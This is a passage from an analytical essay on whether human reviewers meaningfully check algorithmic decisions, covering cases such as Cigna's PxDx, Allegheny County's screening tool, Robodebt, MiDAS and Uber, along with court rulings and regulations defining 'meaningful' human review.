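Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx. Cigna had submitted a declaration that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three had received none, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits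 but let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News quotes him objecting that Cigna's reading of its health plan would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

This ruling doesn't confirm the 1.2 seconds, because at that stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal violation. Evidence may come later, and by August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, both sides asked the court to let them question Cigna's last company witness in mid-October and to set 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs' brief on whether they can sue on behalf of a class of patients. Arguments on that question would run until March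 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two share documents and witnesses.

### Erroneous scores in Allegheny County

When someone phones Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 that software calculates from administrative records. The score estimates the risk that the county will later remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the removal score for any child is 18 or higher, the call gets a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

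A technical fault then created something close to an experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. They analysed 11,802 calls, excluding those the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

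The tool changed which calls the screeners investigated, though the share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Among calls whose correct score called for the mandatory label, they investigated 71%, up from 58% before the tool was introduced. They still declined to investigate 34% of the calls that displayed the label, even though each override needed approval. When the label was wrong, they overrode it in 43% of cases.

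Screeners did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good choices, because after the visits social workers accepted more than half of the families whose scores had been too low for services, compared with 15% of other families in the same range.

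This study is the best evidence here that reviewers corrected a deployed system. It also partly supports Allegheny County's claim that its tool would do little damage because workers would use their discretion. But screeners still investigated 57% of the calls wrongly labeled mandatory, although what the caller told them may have justified some of these investigations. In this study, an error means only that the score differed from the one the model would have given with the right inputs. The model can misjudge a family even when its inputs are correct, and the results of visits don't cover families nobody visited.

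Screeners could correct for the fault without noticing it. They heard the call and could look up the original records, which still contained the right information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and ask whether people who started the job later would do as well. They also suggest that screeners might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. But screeners might instead have trusted the display and stopped looking at the original records.

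### When judges depart from risk scores

American judges have often departed from pretrial risk scores. Supporters expected these tools to cut the number of people in jail before trial, but studies by Stevenson and others, as De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise them, found either no effect or a much smaller fall than expected. One major reason was that judges differed widely in how far they followed the recommendations.

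Some departures from the recommendations also made outcomes less equal. Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after the state introduced risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities in Allegheny County.

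In a hypothetical example, software recommends release for 100 Black and 100 white defendants with the same scores, and judges detain 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. The judges have introduced a gap of ten percentage points in detention rates that the recommendations didn't contain. Someone who saw only the overall override rate of 15% might take it for a healthy use of discretion.

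Judges may have had information that the score left out, so a departure from the score was not necessarily a mistake. Mistakes are hard to identify because a court can see whether a released defendant came back for trial, but not whether a detained defendant would have.

Reviewers may also correct errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had made some recommendations incorrect. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

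### What an override rate can show

An override rate limits how many errors reviewers can have corrected. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong and *o* the override rate.

- If *o* is smaller than *e*, reviewers corrected at most *o*/*e* of the errors.
- If *o* is larger than *e*, at least *o* − *e* of all outputs were correct ones that reviewers overrode.

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs with an override rate of 5%, which means 50 overrides.

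| Wrong outputs | Most errors corrected | Fewest correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 (100%) | 40 |
| 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 |
| 200 | 50 (25%) | 0 |

In every row, it's also possible that reviewers corrected no errors, because all the outputs they overrode could have been correct. Even a reviewer who overrides a wrong output may replace it with another wrong one. For example, a Polish clerk who rejected one of the three profiles could still choose wrongly between the other two.

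To overcome these limits, an investigator needs to know how many outputs were wrong and which ones the reviewers overrode. The data that would help vary by case.

| Reviewers | Data that would show how much they corrected |
|---|---|
| Polish clerks | An independent reassessment of a random sample of profiles; override rates for each job centre; a log of changed interview answers |
| Spanish police | Current override rates for each risk level; the protection given to women with the same score, and any later harm, with and without an override |
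| Cigna's doctors | The number of flagged claims they refused to deny; the time spent on each claim; a new review of randomly chosen denials using patients' records |
| Allegheny screeners | Later outcomes for families they didn't investigate; results for screeners who had never worked without the tool |
| American judges | Departures in each direction, by judge and by defendants' race; outcomes for similar defendants who came before stricter and more lenient judges |

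### How the records compare with the experiments

Polish clerks and Spanish police accepted their systems' outputs more often than participants in most of the experiments did. Their systems may also have been right more often, so the higher acceptance rates don't show that the clerks and police were more deferential. Only the Allegheny data allow a closer comparison.

If screeners investigated about 71% of the calls that correctly displayed the mandatory label, they overrode 29% of correct labels and 43% of wrong ones. That is a signal-detection sensitivity of about 0.4, compared with 0.74 for the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study. For scores that were too low, the screeners' sensitivity was about 0.8. These estimates are rough, and the two studies define an error differently, but they suggest that experienced staff with their own sources of information can do about as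 well at work as physicians did in an experiment. Green concluded that the vast majority of research finds people unable to perform the oversight that policies require. The Allegheny study is a partial exception, since its screeners reduced the effect of the errors but did not come close to removing it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer one explanation for why reviewers defer in some settings and resist in others. Research on automation bias has mostly involved diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer. In other studies, people instead reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Researchers have found this mostly in forecasting tasks, where even the best forecaster is often wrong. The judges fit this pattern, because a pretrial score is a forecast. The Spanish police are an exception, since they reportedly accept 95% of VioGén's forecasts.

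Accountability may explain more of the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions. They suggest this matters for experts in the public eye and elected officials, such as judges. A Polish clerk was also accountable, but she had to type a justification only if she changed the profile.

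## Why do organisations let review become a formality?

Reviewers in very different jobs have ended up confirming nearly every flag, so the way organisations set up the work probably matters more than individual laziness. Journalists, inquiries and courts have documented how this happened in several organisations. Most of these cases had more than one cause, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

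### Targets built on the prediction

Heavy workloads explain part of the problem, as with the Polish clerks. Targets can have the same effect even on reviewers who have time.

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need rehabilitation in a nursing home. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used it to manage care for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public health insurance for older people. The health news outlet STAT investigated how closely staff had to follow the estimates. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, documents that STAT obtained told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the projected number of days. In 2023 the company narrowed this to 1%.

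STAT reporters Ross and Herman describe a patient named Walter, whose projected stay was 16.6 days. Three percent of that is about twelve hours, and one percent is about four. *Denied by AI*, the Online Journalism Awards' summary of the series, calls the 1% an overall target, so it may have applied to many patients together. Even then, a case manager with 20 patients projected to stay 17 days each could exceed the total of 340 days by only 3.4 days. To keep one patient for an extra week, she would have to send others home earlier than projected.

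According to the same summary, employees faced dismissal if they didn't keep almost exactly to the predictions. Some still argued that patients needed longer, but the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). A target for case managers doesn't by itself explain why physicians deferred, since they had the medical authority to disagree.

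UnitedHealth and NaviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide, and a NaviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the company didn't use it to make coverage decisions. NaviHealth also said it based those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. Even if all of this is true, the software could still have determined the date coverage ended. In Walter's case, Ross and Herman found records in which a medical director cited the 16.6 days while saying she no longer met Medicare's criteria.

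Families who sued UnitedHealth allege that patients who appeal denials based on nH Predict win more than 90% of the time. Even if that is correct, the software's error rate across all denials is probably lower, because patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't.

### A written reason for "no"

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action staff should consider next. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

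The benefits agency could easily adopt the same rule. If each explanation takes five minutes, a caseworker who makes no mistakes would spend about 41 hours explaining why she overrode the 495 wrong flags, while one who confirms every flag would have nothing to explain. The rule would therefore give caseworkers more paperwork for each error they catch.

There is an innocent reason for requiring officials to explain only their rejections of a tool's recommendations. These explanations can show the people who maintain the tool where its rules go wrong, while explanations for acceptances would mostly repeat the recommendation. The people who designed the requirement may never have considered that a tired official might accept a recommendation to avoid writing an explanation.

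The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over the same documents. The Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because staff still have to enter it in another system, which gives them a second chance to notice a mistake. But even without targets, an official with a backlog saves time by accepting recommendations.

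The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, citing the user guides. But it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents under freedom of information law, so it did not need to test how officials actually behaved.

In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and another tool. In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of affected migrants say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. That would be unsurprising if the form doesn't ask for any. The lack of reasons doesn't show that the officials failed to think, but it means nobody can check whether they did. Rejection rates before and after a change to the explanation rule would be much better evidence.

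### Flagged families and missing reasons

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

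An official in this position can't check the flag because she doesn't know what it means, so she can only search the file for something wrong. If a third of all families have some gap in their paperwork, she would "confirm" a third of the flags even if the software had picked families at random. Such a search would also hide discrimination, because an official who saw only the missing receipt, and not that nationality had raised the score, had no reason to object.

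The tax authority defended its use of nationality by arguing that the right to benefits depends partly on lawful residence. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument in 2020 and found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory. It later imposed a fine.

Better information would have had only a limited effect, though. The tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. An official who fully understood the score might still have demanded the money because of a missing receipt. Many families also came under suspicion without any risk score, because the authority was investigating their childcare agency. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020 blamed ministers, parliament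 and the courts as well as the tax authority. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who went to court often lost.

### Advisers who couldn't change the formula

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the grading of England's school students in 2020 to illustrate oversight without authority. In March the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to find another way to award grades. Teachers predicted a grade for each student and ranked their students in each subject, and an algorithm adjusted the results using each school's past performance. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS. Ofqual had an External Advisory Group, but the group had no power to alter how the algorithm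 was applied.

The Royal Statistical Society (2020) thought the group also had too few independent members, and offered two of its fellows. It says Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement, which it understood would stop them commenting on the final model for some years. Ofqual (2020) said this was incorrect, because the agreement covered only confidential information shared within the group and members could comment on the model once Ofqual had published it. The dispute matters because advisers without a vote have few other ways to apply pressure than speaking publicly.

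In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*, Ofqual also defended the group, saying it included independent members and had provided advice and expertise while the method was being developed. This is consistent with the EDPS's criticism, because a group can give good advice without anyone being required to follow it.

Ofqual's authority had limits too. Oldroyd (2025), in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on Behalf of the Department for Education*, explains that the education secretary can direct Ofqual to take account of government policy, a power ministers rarely use but used several times during the pandemic. The chair of a House of Commons committee later pointed out to Ofqual that the department had also wanted grades to follow a similar distribution to earlier years, and suggested that perhaps no single authority had made the final decision. That policy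 would have constrained an adviser who wanted to give more weight to individual students, which the Royal Statistical Society thought might have raised grades above the historical trend.

People with more authority than the advisers also knew about the problem, so lack of authority doesn't explain everything. A week before students received their A-level results, Ofqual's board discussed students who were unusual for their school and whose results might therefore be unreliable. According to minutes quoted in Tes' *Ofqual knew GCSE and A-level results were unreliable*, the board "accepted reluctantly" that it had no valid and defensible way to fix this before results came out and would have to rely on appeals.

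The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of grading in all four UK nations, found that there had been little human review of individual results before students received them. The exam regulators had mostly checked the results in aggregate. The review describes concerns about large gaps between calculated and predicted grades as "predictable" and says quality assurance should have covered such cases. After public protests, all four nations reissued grades based on what schools had submitted.

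### When the organisation removes the check

Governments sometimes remove human reviewers rather than weaken their position, as Australia's Robodebt scheme largely did. Before the scheme, compliance officers who found a mismatch between tax records and a welfare recipient's reported income often asked employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the mismatch. If she didn't, the system could divide her annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the average.

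Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would have counted A$500 as unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits. An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that officials had ignored other checks. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet said the scheme needed no change in the law. From March 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department running the scheme didn't challenge those rulings at the tribunal's higher level, where decisions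 were public. It kept using averages until November 2019.

The department defended averaging as a long-standing practice and said recipients could correct the figures. Officials had used averages before, but in a more limited way and alongside human checks. Recipients could correct the figures only if they received the letter, understood it and could still find payslips from years earlier.

Michigan's unemployment agency went further with MiDAS, a system it introduced in October 2013 that could find people guilty of fraud without any human decision. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as grounds for a fraud finding. MiDAS sometimes spread a claimant's income evenly over a longer period, much as Robodebt did. The penalty could be four times the amount the claimant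 supposedly owed.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings, and *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018), an article in IEEE Spectrum, gives the results.

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement seems to have helped, but the agency didn't assign cases to people at random, and the cases people handled may have been more likely to involve real fraud. Putting a person back into the process would not have been enough, since about 9,900 people were wrongly accused in cases where a human had taken part.

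The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and repaid about US$21 million. The state argued that claimants had no right to damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could seek them for violations of the state constitution.

Cost is the simplest explanation for both schemes. Reviewers' salaries appear in the agency's budget, while the cost of a wrong debt falls mostly on the person who receives it. Automation also saves less money if an organisation keeps everyone who used to do the work.

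### Why a check can survive without working

Organisations keep reviewers who correct almost nothing, even though dismissing them would save more money. Meyer and Rowan offered an explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), long before there were rules about human oversight of AI. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as the proper way to run things. A school or agency that has these structures finds it easier to get money, staff and public trust, whether or not they improve its work.

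Such structures can get in the way of daily work, so organisations often separate the structures from the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The official procedure stays in place while employees do the job however is practical. Managers avoid inspecting the results too closely, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. This can happen without a conspiracy, since the benefits agency's director may sincerely believe that her caseworker checks every flag and have no particular wish to verify it.

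A legislature can easily see whether an agency employs a reviewer, but it would need a costly study to learn how many wrong flags she catches. An agency with limited money therefore gets more credit for employing her than for the errors she catches. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reward in public relations, where companies mention a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. The paper also cites the EU's AI Liability Directive, a proposal that lawmakers have since withdrawn. It would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies an incentive to claim that one did. The word "solely" in the GDPR creates a similar incentive.

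Inspections may not solve this, as Power explains in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely re-examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. At the benefits agency, an auditor would check that a review procedure exists, that the caseworker has signed each entry and that a supervisor has looked at the log. The agency then learns to produce work that is easy to audit. According to Power, the audit can become a ritual with no effect on the work, or it can take over the work, so that the caseworker spends her afternoon completing the log instead of phoning employers.

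In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that American anti-discrimination laws were vague about what employers had to do, so personnel managers and lawyers responded with policies, training and grievance procedures. Other employers copied these, and judges gradually came to see them as signs that an employer was obeying the law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) with a sample of more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without examining whether they worked. Symbolic compliance, which means adopting the visible structures a law asks for without changing the practice it was meant to change, had begun to influence how judges interpreted the law.

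Waldman applies the argument to privacy law in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). Companies appoint privacy officers, fill in assessments and buy compliance software, and the people who do this work influence what regulators come to expect. Oversight requirements for automated systems seem vulnerable to the same process because they use similarly open-ended terms, such as "meaningful" and "appropriate".

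These theories can be used to explain almost any ineffective procedure as a symbol, but they don't predict which procedures will fail. They also fit some of the cases better than others. MiDAS made many of its decisions without a reviewer, so its designers were hardly trying to look careful. NaviHealth didn't avoid inspecting its employees' work either. If STAT's reporting is right, it tracked very closely how far their work agreed with the software. The loose connection was between daily practice and the company's claim that the software was only a guide.

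### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who corrects nothing may still be useful to her employer by taking the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

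In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to stay alert, alone and for hours, in case the software failed. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

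The benefits agency's caseworker is in a similar position. Her name is on all 590 decisions, but nobody signed the decision to give her two minutes for each. If a newspaper finds a family that lost its home because of one of them, the log will show that she confirmed the flag. Green argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and shirk responsibility for the harm.

Fear of blame can also make a caseworker's review worse. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. A caseworker who confirms a wrong flag can at least say that she followed the software, but if she clears a fraudster it flagged, she has overridden it on the record.

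Senior people are sometimes blamed too, however. The Robodebt commission criticised ministers and senior officials by name, and the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal in January 2021. Both followed years of pressure from victims, lawyers and journalists, and a single wrongful decision is unlikely to attract as much.

### When a formality gains force

Some procedures that organisations adopt for show are later followed in practice. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that officially adopted a new budgeting procedure but kept allocating money in the old way. To keep up appearances, the agency needed staff who understood the new procedure. These staff believed in it, and as they became more numerous and influential, the agency started to use it. Similarly, a benefits agency that hires a serious head of oversight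 to please the legislature might end up with real oversight.

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, used data on 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to study which diversity measures were followed by more women and Black people in management. Diversity training had little effect. Employers did better when they made particular people responsible for diversity, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff, and training also worked better at those employers. The employers weren't randomly assigned, so those that created these roles may have been more committed from the start. Still, the finding is some evidence that compliance structures can change outcomes.

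Researchers disagree about how much corporate privacy programmes affect business practice. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) found that vague rules had given leading corporate privacy officers room to build influence and bring privacy into business decisions. Waldman interviewed engineers and other technology workers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and found that little of this had reached the people designing products. Both findings could be right, because a head of oversight may sincerely describe a strong programme that caseworkers have never noticed.

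People can also sue an organisation over wording that it may have regarded as a formality. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims over nH Predict but let the claims for breach of contract continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the families could argue that the company had broken its promise by using an algorithm instead. They still have to prove this, but without that promise the judge might have dismissed the whole case.

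### Decay and evasion

Review can decline without anyone wanting it to. Suppose the benefits agency starts with 40 flags a week and gives its caseworker 20 hours to review them, or half an hour each. If the number of flags grows by 20% a year and her hours stay the same, after five years she has about 100 flags a week and twelve minutes for each. At some point she stops phoning employers. New colleagues who learn the job from her don't know that it used to include those calls.

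This kind of decay is probably common, but it leaves few records because nobody formally decides to stop checking. Inquiries tend to document decisions, so they may make deliberate evasion look more typical than it is.

Even in a well-documented case, it can be hard to tell whether officials knowingly broke the law or made a mistake. In 2021, Justice Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement for Robodebt's victims that had been reached before trial. He was not persuaded that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Two years later the Royal Commission, which could compel witnesses and documents, had the 2014 legal advice and concluded that cabinet had been misled. It also found that in 2018 the department had obtained draft advice from a law firm that income averaging was unlawful, and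 had never asked for a final version.

How managers respond to a warning is often the best evidence of their intent. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote a memo advising that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on it, and the memo became public only in 2020. After NaviHealth's staff objected that patients needed more time, the company narrowed its target for the gap between actual and predicted stays from 3% to 1%. It may have believed that the predictions were usually right, but it made the change deliberately.

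Ofqual's board was also warned and let the results go out. But it had only days left and no remedy it considered valid. The Office for Statistics Regulation found that the teams involved had acted with "honesty and integrity". The students with unreliable grades still had to wait for an appeal or a change of policy.

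## What do courts and regulators accept as a real review?

Most courts and regulators look for signs that a reviewer considered more than the system's output and could have changed the decision. They rarely ask how many errors the review catches. The signs they look for vary, so the same quick approval can count as a human decision under one law and an automated one under another.

### When the score is already the decision

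The leading European judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only informed its clients, who made the actual decisions.

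Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision "based solely on automated processing", which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. If it couldn't, she might never get an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it hadn't made a decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

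The CJEU held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

The test in the judgment is, in effect, whether the bank's staff make much difference to applicants with low scores. The judgment doesn't describe a competent reviewer. If the bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, its staff may have thought hard about the two exceptions, but the score still practically determines the outcome for the other 98.

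The CJEU gave no percentage, so a bank that refused 60 of the 100 applicants would be a harder case. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges accepted the Wiesbaden court's description of how much banks rely on the score. The judges also stressed the gap created when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, which leaves some doubt about how the ruling applies to organisations that do both. The test measures how much a decision depends on the score and does not check whether the score is right.

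### Uber's two signatures

The Amsterdam courts looked more closely at what reviewers had done. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that software flagged unusual activity, a specialist team in Kraków investigated, and two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that humans had made these decisions.

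The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' part in the decisions was more than symbolic. Uber hadn't explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. The court treated the decisions as automated and ordered Uber to explain them. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber still hadn't told two drivers enough and owed €584,000 in penalties.

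The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match. Uber also had two reviewers who agreed, but that didn't help it in Amsterdam, because the court wanted to know what the reviewers knew and did. Uber had to show this, which matters a great deal when only the company has the records.

In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that between 2018 and 2022 software suspended accounts for suspected fraud and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. The authority found no human involvement at all, so it didn't have to decide how much would have been enough. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber is appealing and says people now take part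 in these decisions. Someone could still test that claim as the Court of Appeal did in 2023.

### A judge with a warning label

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required less of the person using the score. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS risk scores that rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

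Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He couldn't check whether the scores were accurate because the formula was a trade secret. The scores also described groups of offenders rather than him, and COMPAS took gender into account. The court had to decide whether a judge could use such a tool.

It allowed judges to use COMPAS as long as the score doesn't determine the sentence. A judge must give other reasons that support the sentence independently, and the report must contain five written warnings:

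- The formula is secret.
- The scores rest on data about groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its developers didn't design it for sentencing.

The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the supreme court upheld the sentence. But a judge who has already seen a score may not know what he would have done without it. The warnings are also general, like the one that didn't stop professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study from following a discriminatory model.

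Still, judges are better placed than most reviewers. They hear both sides in public, have a full file, answer to no one who wants the score followed, and must give reasons that a higher court can examine. The Wisconsin court may have required so little because it assumed these safeguards. A benefits caseworker who saw the same warnings on a screen would have far fewer of them.

### How regulators define "meaningful"

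Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, oversight counts as human involvement only if it is meaningful rather than "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* accordingly treats a decision as "solely" automated if it is made without meaningful human intervention.

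The UK wrote this reading into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act sets no minimum steps for the reviewer but lets ministers specify by regulation which arrangements count.

The UK has also changed what happens when a review fails the test. In the EU, a solely automated decision with serious effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. The UK now allows most such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, which include informing people and letting them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British company therefore has less reason than a German one to pretend that a person reviews its decisions, though it would still avoid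 the duty to provide these safeguards if the pretence were believed.

In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK regulator, the ICO, applies the test to recruitment software. Hiring managers and psychologists often help design the models that score candidates, but this isn't enough. A person must also be involved in the decision about every candidate, not just those who score highly. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reviews only the top 50, those 50 get a human decision but the other 950 are rejected automatically.

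California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow for significant decisions from January 2027, give the most explicit definition of a real review. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. If the review meets these requirements, the rules on automated decisions don't apply. Otherwise, people generally get a notice, a right to information about the decision, and a right to opt out or appeal to a person.

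All of these definitions cover the reviewer's authority, and most also cover the reviewer's knowledge. None includes a minimum review time or a measure of how often reviewers correct the system.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The article currently starts from a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new version would instead list the cases in which organisations may make them. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders that want to refuse loans automatically now have to answer the objection that their staff could make the decision, and the new wording would remove that objection.

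The part of the package that became law in July 2026 amended the AI Act but left Article 22 unchanged. If the proposed change to Article 22 also became law, fewer companies would need to claim that somebody reviewed each decision, which might reduce token review by making it unnecessary. People would still have the right to human intervention afterwards, but they would have to ask for it.

### California's rule on dismissals

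American bills describe the human role in many ways. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found some that require "oversight", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review", and others that require a human to be the "final" decision-maker. California's SB 947, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, uses a less common word, "corroborate". From 1 July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.

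According to the text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on an automated system must have a person corroborate the decision. That person can use personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses, but can also use the data that went into the system's output. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

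Allowing reviewers to rely on the same data the software used is a serious weakness. If software wrongly records that a worker was idle for five hours, a manager can open the record, see five hours and treat the output as confirmed. SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, compares this to checking a machine's homework with the machine's own numbers. Such a check would catch an error in the calculation but not in the data.

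The bill seems to have been stronger at first. The author's press release on senate approval, the California State Senate's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, referred to "independent verification", but the release on final passage, the California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, mentioned only "verification". An earlier version, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 947*, would also have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the only or primary input, and would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data. Under the final text, workers can instead ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of that data.

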